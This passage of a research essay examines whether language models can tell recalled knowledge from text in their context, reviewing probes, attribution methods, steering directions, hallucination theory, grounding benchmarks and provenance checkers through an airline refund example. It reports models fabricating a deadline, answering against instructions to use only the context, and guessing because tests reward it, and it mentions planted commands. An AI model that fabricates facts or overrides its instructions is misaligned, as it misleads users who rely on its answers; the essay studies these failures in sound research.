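Whether a document was in the pretraining data is also only a rough proxy for the source of an answer. The model may read the answer from a document it saw in pretraining, since that document is still in the context, and a document it never saw may resemble something it did learn. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method can't certify which source any single answer used.

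The classifier may not even be detecting membership. The familiar passages came from copies of Wikipedia made before 20 March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after 1 February 2018, so the classifier might be picking up differences between older and newer articles. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with unfamiliar passages on similar topics to the familiar ones, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.06. But passages on the same topic can still come from different years. The models also came out in 2024, so their training data could easily have included Wikipedia pages from after February 2018. If it did, both groups were familiar and may differ mainly in age.

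Results on other datasets don't settle the matter. The method scored 0.84 to 0.97 at separating books in a known training collection from other books, but fell to chance, at 0.48 to 0.55, on a third dataset, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the familiar and unfamiliar texts in MIMIR coming from different collections, which confuses whether a text was in the training data with where it came from. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because texts from two different collections should be easier to tell apart, whatever the classifier was detecting. A simpler explanation, that the method responds to something peculiar to the first two datasets, fits the failure at least as well.

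Yu and colleagues also added random noise to groups of layers. Their classifier's accuracy fell by 0.02 when the noise was in the later layers of Llama, and by 0.41 when it was in some early layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The result, which they describe as causal evidence, shows that those layers matter to the signal. It can't show that the model relies on the signal when it answers, because the experiment measured the classifier's accuracy and not the model's answers.

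### Tracing an answer back to the context

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, avoided guessing what a model had learned in pretraining by teaching it the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned three open models (trained them further) on texts about computing and security. They then wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each context contained three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning, in random order.

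They used these to test four context attribution methods, which score each part of a context by how much it contributed to the answer. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM delete parts of the context and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. TokenShapley uses hidden states.

The passages' scores changed after the model learned their contents through fine-tuning, although one might want a passage that supports the answer to keep its score. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. With the three deletion methods, scores also tended to fall after fine-tuning.

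We learn little from removing a passage when the model also knows the answer from training, as with a 90-day rule that is both in the document and in the weights. In one of the paper's examples, a passage from a software manual correctly says that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. A model that has already learned this gives the same answer without the passage, so the passage scores near zero. Software that discarded low-scoring passages would then discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

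Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish the fine-tuning passages from new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this failure comes from the design of the test. Each method produces a single score, and a low score can mean either that the model already had the information or that the passage was irrelevant. The labels also record whether the model had trained on a passage, which isn't quite the same as which source it used for the answer.

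In AttriWiki, each answer could come from only one source, memory or the document, and a probe on hidden states can usually tell which. When both sources could supply the answer, deleting the document doesn't show which one the model used, and the best evidence from hidden states is more about the document's history than about where the answer came from.

### When the document contradicts the model

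When a document contradicts what a model has memorized, the model's answer shows which source it used. If the document places Paris in England and the model answers "England", it must have used the document. Researchers have used such cases to look for the mechanisms that determine which source a model uses.

Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, traced named entities through a model's layers with a probe they could apply to any name. They found that separate sets of heads carry knowledge from the context and knowledge from the weights. When the sources disagreed, traces of the losing answer remained in layer after layer. When the sources agreed, their contributions added up, and the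 total determined how strongly they influenced the output.

Separate routes would help source tracking, because a model could in principle use the route to tell where information came from. However, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the most influential heads often contribute to both the remembered answer and the one in the context. The two findings may be compatible, because a head can contribute to both answers even if most of the information travels separately. But they suggest that researchers can't sort heads cleanly into ones for memory and ones for reading. And when contributions from memory and the document are added together, the total doesn't show how much came from each.

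Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, changed which source a model used. They gave models a false context such as "The capital of France is London", a question about the capital of France, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. A model passed an item only if it answered correctly under both instructions, which in this example meant Paris when told to ignore the context and London when told to use it. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B passed 95% of the items used as the baseline for the steering test.

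Next they ran the fine-tuned model on pairs of inputs that differed only in the instruction, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the attention heads' outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answers appeared only in later layers, and layer 24 seemed important for loading either one. So the model apparently selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

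They then looked for a single direction in layer 16 that carries the decision. If u is that direction, with length 1, they could replace a hidden state h with

h̃ = h − (u · h)u + cu

This replaces h's component along u with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. They deleted the instruction from the input and set c to 6 to make the model answer from the context, or to −6 to make it answer from memory. The fine-tuned model then passed 83% of the items. The same direction worked in the version of Llama without the fine-tuning, which passed 73%, well above its score with written instructions. Similar directions worked in models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Across versions of Llama, performance on the task had a correlation of 0.91 with how far apart the two instructions were along the direction.

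This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because when Minder and colleagues changed something inside the model, its choice of source changed too. But they found the direction by varying an instruction, and it encodes which source the model should use. That doesn't show that it also records where a piece of content came from. An airline clerk told to work only from the files could do so and still be unable to say afterwards which file a figure was in.

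The control also appears weaker in other settings. Minder and colleagues found that steering worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context, and less well when the context changed one step of a calculation. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied conflicts in programming, where a model's memory of software may be out of date. It reports detecting conflicts with up to 81% accuracy, but steering improved on a random baseline by at most 12.6%. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses separate directions for memory and context, which allows an answer to draw on both. The bereavement reply would need both, since it combines the page's rules with a general understanding of what a refund is. The same paper finds that the effect of writing out reasoning before answering aligns closely with the context direction.

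Customers also don't say which source to trust, so the model has to decide. According to *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), earlier research found that models go by their own confidence, preferring memory for facts they know well and the context for less familiar ones. That habit is sensible for the capital of France but poor for an airline's refund deadline, where the airline's own page should take precedence even if the model has a strong general expectation. The paper's experiments suggest that the habit depends on training data. Models learned to use both sources well only when documents repeated information, contradicted themselves to a moderate degree, and covered some facts far more often than others. Contradictions may help because a model that never meets an unreliable document has little reason to learn when to rely on its memory.

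### A trace that the model may not use

Premise 3 is that models mark origin weakly, or by cues that anyone can imitate. The claim that the marking is weak looks mostly wrong for the distinction between recalling and reading, at least for short factual answers when only one source was available. In three models, a linear formula could make the distinction from the first token of the reply. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, well behind today's, but there is no obvious reason why larger ones would have lost the information.

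The second half holds up better. An unrelated paragraph containing the right words misled the probes fairly often, so the mark isn't entirely independent of surface overlap. None of these experiments tested a document written to pass for the model's own memory, or the distinction between a user and a web page, which researchers study with other probes trained on roles.

The AttriWiki probe doesn't show whether the model uses the mark. The two strongest results here both involve layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe gave that layer the most weight at the start of a reply, and Minder and colleagues found their direction there. But a layer has room for thousands of directions, so the shared layer doesn't establish that the results are connected. The probe's direction might be the one that controls the choice, a later effect of that choice, or something unrelated to it.

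An experiment could test whether the model uses the mark as source tracking requires by shifting hidden states along the AttriWiki direction while it answers, keeping the text the same. If the model does use it, shifting a figure it had read towards "recalled" should make it hedge or stop crediting the airline's page. If the wording stayed the same, the assistant would not be using the mark to write its replies, though the airline could still build a warning system on the probe.

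## Guesses presented as knowledge

The AttriWiki probe would have to label the invented 90-day deadline "recalled", although the weights probably held no record of this airline's rules. More likely, the model derived the deadline from a general pattern that companies close refund claims after some round number of days. This is the hardest kind of case for the thesis, because the model had no source to lose track of.

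### Whether a guess is a source error

A defender of the thesis can reply that the model still confused two origins. The people who falsely remembered hearing "needle" had no source for it either, yet psychologists treat their mistake as a source error. Likewise, "90 days" could come from a stored fact or a general pattern, and under premise 1, the model must hedge if it came from the pattern.

The opposite reply is that a model has no such pair of origins. For a person, hearing a word and thinking of it are different events, but a language model produces "Paris" and "90 days" by the same calculation from the same weights. The two answers differ in how strongly training favoured each over the alternatives, which is a difference in confidence. Most people are sure that Paris is the capital of France without remembering where they learned it, so they can tell that they know something without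 knowing its source.

The second reply seems right for facts like that one, which appear in thousands of the documents a model was trained on. The first is stronger for a fact that appears in only one document, because the model can only have learned it there. Both replies create problems for the thesis. If guesses are not source errors, a large class of fabrications has nothing to do with source tracking. If they are, premise 5 is harder to believe, because whatever distinguishes stored facts from guesses would also have to help distinguish a customer from a web page.

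Invented citations are a hard case because a citation is itself a claim about a source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, from Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so ChatGPT had the university right, the year off by one and the title wrong. A single sentence can therefore mix recalled words with guessed ones, and labelling the whole answer as either would be incorrect.

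They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such inconsistency as typical of confabulation, in which a model answers without enough knowledge. Repeating a question is therefore a rough way to detect a guess without examining the model's internals. It might not work on the airline's assistant, because a model with a strong expectation about refunds could guess 90 days every time.

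### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues offer the main rival to the thesis, since they explain fabrication without any appeal to source tracking. They begin with pretraining and compare producing statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors at all. A base model, which has been through pretraining but no further training, gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

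err = p̂(E)

The same model can also judge statements. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's verdict on x is "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

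The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements above the threshold, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

so δ is zero when the model gives those statements as much probability in total as they have in the training distribution.

The inequality follows from adding up the two kinds of wrong verdict:

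1. The model accepts some share of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have at least that share of the model's probability.
2. The model rejects a share 1 − p(A) of the valid statements, which is at most 1 − p̂(A) + δ. Here 1 − p̂(A) is the probability the model gives to everything at or below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, and the rest belongs to errors.
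3. The two shares therefore add up to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. They also add up to 2 · err_iiv, because each covers half of the test.

Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model assigns a probability of 1/365 to each of 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies only the valid statements in the test, so err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is zero. The inequality then puts the error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

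The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", which counts as valid. Always doing so would reduce its error rate to zero, but would raise δ to 1 if the training text always states a date. Pretraining discourages this because, whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of all the statements in A up or down would improve the model's fit to its training text, so training tends to push δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, since a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates.

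Some errors the theory covers don't involve guessing a fact. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The task is hard partly because models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. A perfect record of sources would not help with the counting, and it would help with the falsehoods only if the model could also identify the unreliable sources.

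The theory also doesn't distinguish a memory from a lucky guess. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, notes that a fact in that framework is any statement the document distribution can contain. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces something absent from Wikipedia. A correct guess therefore counts as a fact, even though the model had no more grounds for it than for a wrong one.

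### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a question it cannot answer. They count the questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. If N is the number of training examples and S is the set of these questions, the singleton rate is

sr = |S|/N

The idea comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist lists the birds seen in a new forest, and a fifth of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird will be of a species not yet listed is then about one in five. In the same way, the facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the model has never seen, though it may well have memorised the ones that appear once.

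Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is an approximation, and the full theorem subtracts a little. It holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training data state birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only one for that person. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound is

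err ≥ 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

So a well-calibrated base model would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time if it were asked about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of at least 8%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, contrasts such facts, like a pet's birthday, with spelling. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a pet's birthday. One airline's refund deadline is more like the birthday, and a model may also give a plausible wrong answer based on other airlines' deadlines.

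### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and the rest of the paper is about why training often fails to do so. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the assistant's guess of 90 days has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that searches and finds no deadline, like the airline's assistant, still scores better by guessing one.

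Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so an answer with a probability q of being right earns on average

q − 9(1 − q) = 10q − 9

which is above zero only if q is above 0.9.

The theory conflicts most with the thesis in its argument about grading. The argument about pretraining still allows a role for source tracking, because a model that could tell stored facts from guesses could use the difference to decide when to abstain. But if tests reward guessing, a model may keep guessing even if it can tell the two apart perfectly. Premise 4 would then be false for this kind of fabrication. However, Kalai and colleagues prove only that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, and they report no experiment in which changing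 the grading reduced fabrications. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper.

### Features for known and unknown names

Changing the grading would achieve little if nothing inside a model distinguished knowledge from guesswork. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state x as a sum of directions:

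x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, and the number a in front of it is how active the feature is. Only a few features are active at once. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labelled examples, and researchers then work out what each one responds to.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them did this for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and a made-up film, "20 Angry Men".

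They then asked the chat version of that model 100 questions about unknown names while changing the features. They raised a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Deleting this feature's direction from the weights made the model decline far less often than usual. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown when it had declined to answer without the change.

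This is good evidence that the feature governs behaviour, because the questions stayed the same and only the internal signal changed. The change had to be very large, though, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The feature seems to work partly through attention. Certain attention heads fetch facts associated with a name, and raising the unknown-name feature makes them attend less to the name, even when the model knows the name.

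The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Chat training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This fits well with Kalai and colleagues' argument, since pretraining would supply the signal and later training would determine whether the model acts on it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a similar arrangement in which the model declines to answer by default. Features for known names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress this default and let the model answer. This could explain some fabrications. For example, the name of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress this default even when the model doesn't know the fact requested.

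But these features respond to the name, not to the particular fact. A model may have been trained on plenty of text about bereavement fares but none about this airline's deadline, and the familiar topic could make it answer when it should decline. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature more closely related to the answer in another small Gemma chat model. It was typically more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. It also responded to text about information that had not been disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

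The models' own reports were less useful. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

These features are more like recognising a face than remembering where one met the person. They can help a model decide whether to answer, but they don't identify the document or party that supplied the information. They don't support premise 5, and the experimenters didn't test whether changing them affects whether a model follows planted commands.

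### How often current models guess

A model's accuracy alone doesn't show how often it fabricates, because it can miss a question either by answering wrongly or by abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, separates the two. It tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and reports a hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

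This is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The benchmark also has a net score, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none for abstentions. A score of 0 means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered.

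When the most accurate model didn't have the answer, it still gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. A low hallucination rate doesn't require accuracy, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% right.

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 17 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1, and about 9 points fewer right ones. If Claude Fable 5.1 withheld answers at random, it would lose about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. The comparison is loose because the two models don't know the same things, but it suggests that Carbon has a usable signal of which answers are guesses, rather than just being more cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 may have a weaker signal, or an equally good one and training that favours answering. Only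 the first possibility would support premise 3, and the scores alone don't show which is true.

Models have improved a lot on this measure. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. The top score is now 54, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

### Training a model to name its sources

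Ordinary pretraining does nothing to tie a fact to the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to change that. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents with their identifiers. They then used questions about half the documents to teach it to give an answer followed by the identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

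When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right document in the test. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer. A method that added less text also worked. The identifier appeared once, at the end, and the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Training also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

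The model trained with identifiers also answered more questions correctly than one trained without them, which got 80.9% right. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the identifiers tied its answers more closely to the training data. But when they used random eight-digit identifiers, correct answers rose further, to 95.9%, while correct citations fell to 39.8%. This makes their explanation doubtful, because if better source tracking had improved the answers, correct citations would probably have risen too.

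The experiment also provides little evidence about guesses. Every test question had its answer in exactly one document, and software restricted the model to identifiers of real documents. The model could still cite the wrong document, and nothing taught it to cite none. A model trained this way might cite a real page about refunds as the source of the 90-day deadline, which would make the guess more convincing. Facts that appear in thousands of documents are another problem because they have no single source.

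*The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a 2026 position paper, argues that developers should not rely on a model's weights to show where facts came from, particularly as models learn from increasingly synthetic data. It proposes that in factual settings a system should state a claim only if it can attach identifiers of evidence that entails it, and otherwise abstain. One part of the system would write the text and a separate part would authorise the claims. The Parametric Leakage Ratio would quantify the factual claims the system makes without evidence.

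This rule would have blocked the 90-day deadline, because nothing on the airline's page entails it. It would also block correct facts that a model remembers but can't document. The rule requires only corroborative attribution, so a claim can begin as a memory or a guess as long as a document supports it. A system could follow the rule even if its model couldn't tell memories from guesses. In that case, a fall in fabrications would be due to the separate check, not to better source tracking by the model.

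## Answers tied to retrieved documents

A system that may state only what a document supports needs documents to draw on. Many systems, including the airline's assistant, get them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds text related to a question and adds it to the model's context before the model answers.

In a typical RAG system, software cuts a company's pages into passages. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. The software converts the question in the same way and compares it with each passage:

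similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. The highest-scoring passages go into the context, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The score mostly reflects subject matter, so a bereavement page that omits the deadline can score about as high as one that states it, and a page that someone has tampered with can score just as high.

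The assistant already had the right page when it made up the 90 days, so missing facts can't be the only reason models fabricate. If they were, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) would nearly eliminate the problem.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To measure grounding, researchers split a reply into separate claims and check each one against the documents. Suppose the assistant's full reply in the first run was this:

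| Sentence in the reply | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|
| I'm sorry for your loss. | Nothing to check |
| Bereavement fares cover customers travelling because of a death in the immediate family. | Yes |
| Please send your booking number and a death certificate. | Yes |
| You have 90 days from your flight to claim. | No |

The page supports two of the three claims, so an average over claims would give the reply 0.67. Some benchmarks are stricter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, counts a reply as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so this reply would score 0.

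Deleting the last sentence would leave only supported statements, but the reply would no longer address the customer's question about whether she could still claim. Cheng and colleagues also fail replies like this, since otherwise a model could score well by being vague. To pass, the assistant would have to tell her that the page gives no deadline.

The all-or-nothing rule gives models lower scores than a claim-by-claim average would. If a reply makes ten claims, and each independently has a 97% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

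Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and told them to answer using nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the end of 2025, with 74.2%. Keeping to a document is evidently a different ability from recalling facts from memory, which a separate test measured. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, with 69.0%, but higher on recall, with 76.4% against 63.2%. OpenAI's o3 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on recall by 57.1% to 30.6% but lost on grounding by 36.2% to 62.1%. Developers have since released several stronger generations, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

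Results are worse when models have to find their own documents. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and software fetched the sources to check whether they supported the claims. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%, and cited material often did not support the claim.

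All of these figures depend on the judges. Cheng and colleagues used two language models as judges and compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 replies. The judges' F1 scores for identifying ungrounded replies were only 0.46 and 0.50. Careful labelling is also hard. The labels in *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark of claims from long research reports, were 60.8% accurate at first and 90.9% accurate after three rounds of auditing. Small differences between models' scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

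### Training a model to keep to its context

Developers can also train models to rely on the documents they receive. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, did this with a method named CANOE. They took about 30,000 simple facts from Wikidata, an open database, and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them. This gave them 10,000 training questions of four kinds:

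- **Straightforward:** the passage states the answer.
- **Reasoning-required:** the model has to connect two to four facts.
- **Inconsistent:** the context mixes passages about different facts, in random order.
- **Counterfactual:** the passage contradicts common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory gets it wrong.

For each question, the model writes some reasoning, a long answer and a short one. If the question is where Super Mario comes from, the long answer might be a full sentence and the short one just "Japan". The reward is a sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

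reward = accuracy + proxy + format

The accuracy part checks the short answer against the known one, and the format part checks the layout. The proxy part scores the long answer, which software can't easily check. Si and colleagues replace the passage with the model's long answer and ask the question again. If the model still gets the short answer right, the long answer gets the point. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts that score above the average for that question.

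The proxy can miss fabricated details in an otherwise correct answer. If the question was which documents to send, a long answer that listed them correctly and then added a made-up deadline would still get full marks.

Even so, training helped on long answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of summaries with no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4%. The model's average score across 11 tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3, compared with 58.8 for GPT-4o and only 50.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Part of this gain came from how the answers were worded, because most of the short-answer tests required an exact match with the expected answer. On one factual test, the exact-match score rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, but 59.3% of the original model's answers already contained the right one. When an answer only has to contain the right words, the average gain falls from 22.6 points to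 16.2.

A bigger limitation for the airline is that every passage in CANOE's training contains an answer, so nothing teaches the model to report that a page doesn't contain one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what Greeks say when they break plates. The original Qwen model replied that the passages didn't mention it. The trained model found a passage about a sitcom in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be common in Greek culture. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the answer is correct. But the same tendency to find an answer somewhere in the context could produce a wrong answer when the page has none.

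### When the page has no answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested exactly this. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, pairs each of 3,344 questions with two contexts that differ as little as possible. One contains the evidence needed to answer and the other doesn't. For the airline, this would mean asking about the deadline once with a page that gives it and once with the page as it stands. The prompt tells the model to use only the context and otherwise to reply "I don't know". A model can then fail in two ways:

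over-answering = P(it answers, given insufficient context)

over-abstention = P(it replies "I don't know", given sufficient context)

Of 39 open models, 35 leaned clearly towards over-answering, meaning that they answered questions whose context was insufficient. Llama-3.1-8B answered 49% of such questions and declined 9% of those whose context was sufficient. Google's Gemma-4-31B did better, at 23% and 7%. Writing out reasoning first usually made over-answering worse. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve Qwen models with and without this step, and ten over-answered more with it. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%.

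Some of these answers were correct even though the context no longer supported them, so the models were probably using parametric knowledge against instructions. Within most model families, larger models did this more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible if it rewards correct answers and treats abstention as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests.

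They then trained four small models with a reward for answering when the context was sufficient and abstaining when it was not. Some questions were single-hop, which one passage can answer, and others were multi-hop, which require facts from several. In two training runs, the sufficient contexts all came from one kind of question and the insufficient ones all came from the other. In a third run, each question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context.

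| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

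In the first two training runs, the model mostly learned to answer or decline based on the type of question and made little use of the evidence. Its performance would have looked nearly perfect on a test limited to the kinds of examples it had trained on. In the second run, for instance, it answered almost every single-hop question with sufficient context and declined almost every multi-hop question without it. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern more weakly, so some models are more prone to this shortcut than others. Models trained on the instruction hierarchy could learn similar shortcuts.

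The paired training is more encouraging. The model over-answered far less, and when the context was sufficient, its correct answers on single-hop questions rose from 73.4% to 86.2%. That number would have fallen if the model had only become more cautious. So a model can learn to decide whether to answer based on a page's content, and it fabricates less when it does.

This gives some support to premise 4, but it isn't the test the premise needs, because nobody looked inside the models to see what had changed. The training may have made the models better at telling whether a page supports an answer without making them better at telling where the answer came from. An answer recalled from memory would also pass if the page happened to confirm it.

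### A true claim credited to the wrong source

A reply can also pass every test so far and still misstate the source of a claim. Suppose the assistant's search returns one page from the airline and one from a partner airline, and the partner's page gives customers 90 days. The assistant tells the customer that "our policy" allows 90 days. A checker that pools the text of both pages finds support for the claim and accepts it.

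Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, call this error cross-source conflation. Their example is a medical assistant that credits a patient's chart with the finding that a drug reduced deaths, when the finding came from a published trial. They built a checker for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It keeps each tool's output separate and works as follows:

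1. It splits the answer into single claims.
2. It compares each claim's embedding with the average embedding of each source and picks the closest source.
3. It estimates whether that source supports the claim, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, along with checks on details such as numbers and dates.
4. It compares the source it picked with the one the answer names or implies.

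If any claim fails, the checker blocks the whole answer. On 361 claims from recorded medical conversations, it blocked 99.3% of the claims it should have, but about a third of the claims it blocked were fine. It picked the right source for 85.8% of the claims that had one, though this was easier than it sounds because each had at most two candidate sources.

In a harder set with many similar sources, it picked the right one only 50.3% of the time, and 39.2% when the candidates included the wrong patient's chart on the same topic. It still blocked unsupported claims well on this set, with an F1 score of 0.846. The second step probably explains much of this gap, since embeddings are good at matching subjects and two patients' charts can cover the same subject.

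The checker can also send a blocked answer for repair. It blocked 173 of 281 full answers, and all 173 passed after repair. In 144 of those, though, the repair replaced whatever was still unverified with a cautious statement that made no claim.

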